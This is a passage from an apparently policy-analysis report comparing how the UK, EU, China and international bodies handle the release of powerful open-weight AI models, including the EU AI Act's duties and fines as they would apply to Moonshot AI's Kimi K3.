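| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Scientific research and tests | Compared misuse with research and commercial benefits, with little on concentration | Left open, by design |
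| China | No published review | Promoted openness while reserving control over sensitive technology | Proposed export licensing |

The British position is closest to NTIA's, but the Lords committee was more willing to require tests. Only the European Union has binding safety duties that apply specifically to the most powerful open-weight models before release. The EU has not set a level of danger at which a developer must keep the weights private, so a lot still depends on how the Commission judges each developer's assessment.

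Governments had different powers over Kimi K3. The UK could only test the model and publish the results. If Moonshot AI exceeded the computing threshold and offered the model in Europe, the AI Act required the company to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and the Commission could fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher. China's government was best placed to stop the release because Moonshot AI is based there, but it has published the least about how it would decide.
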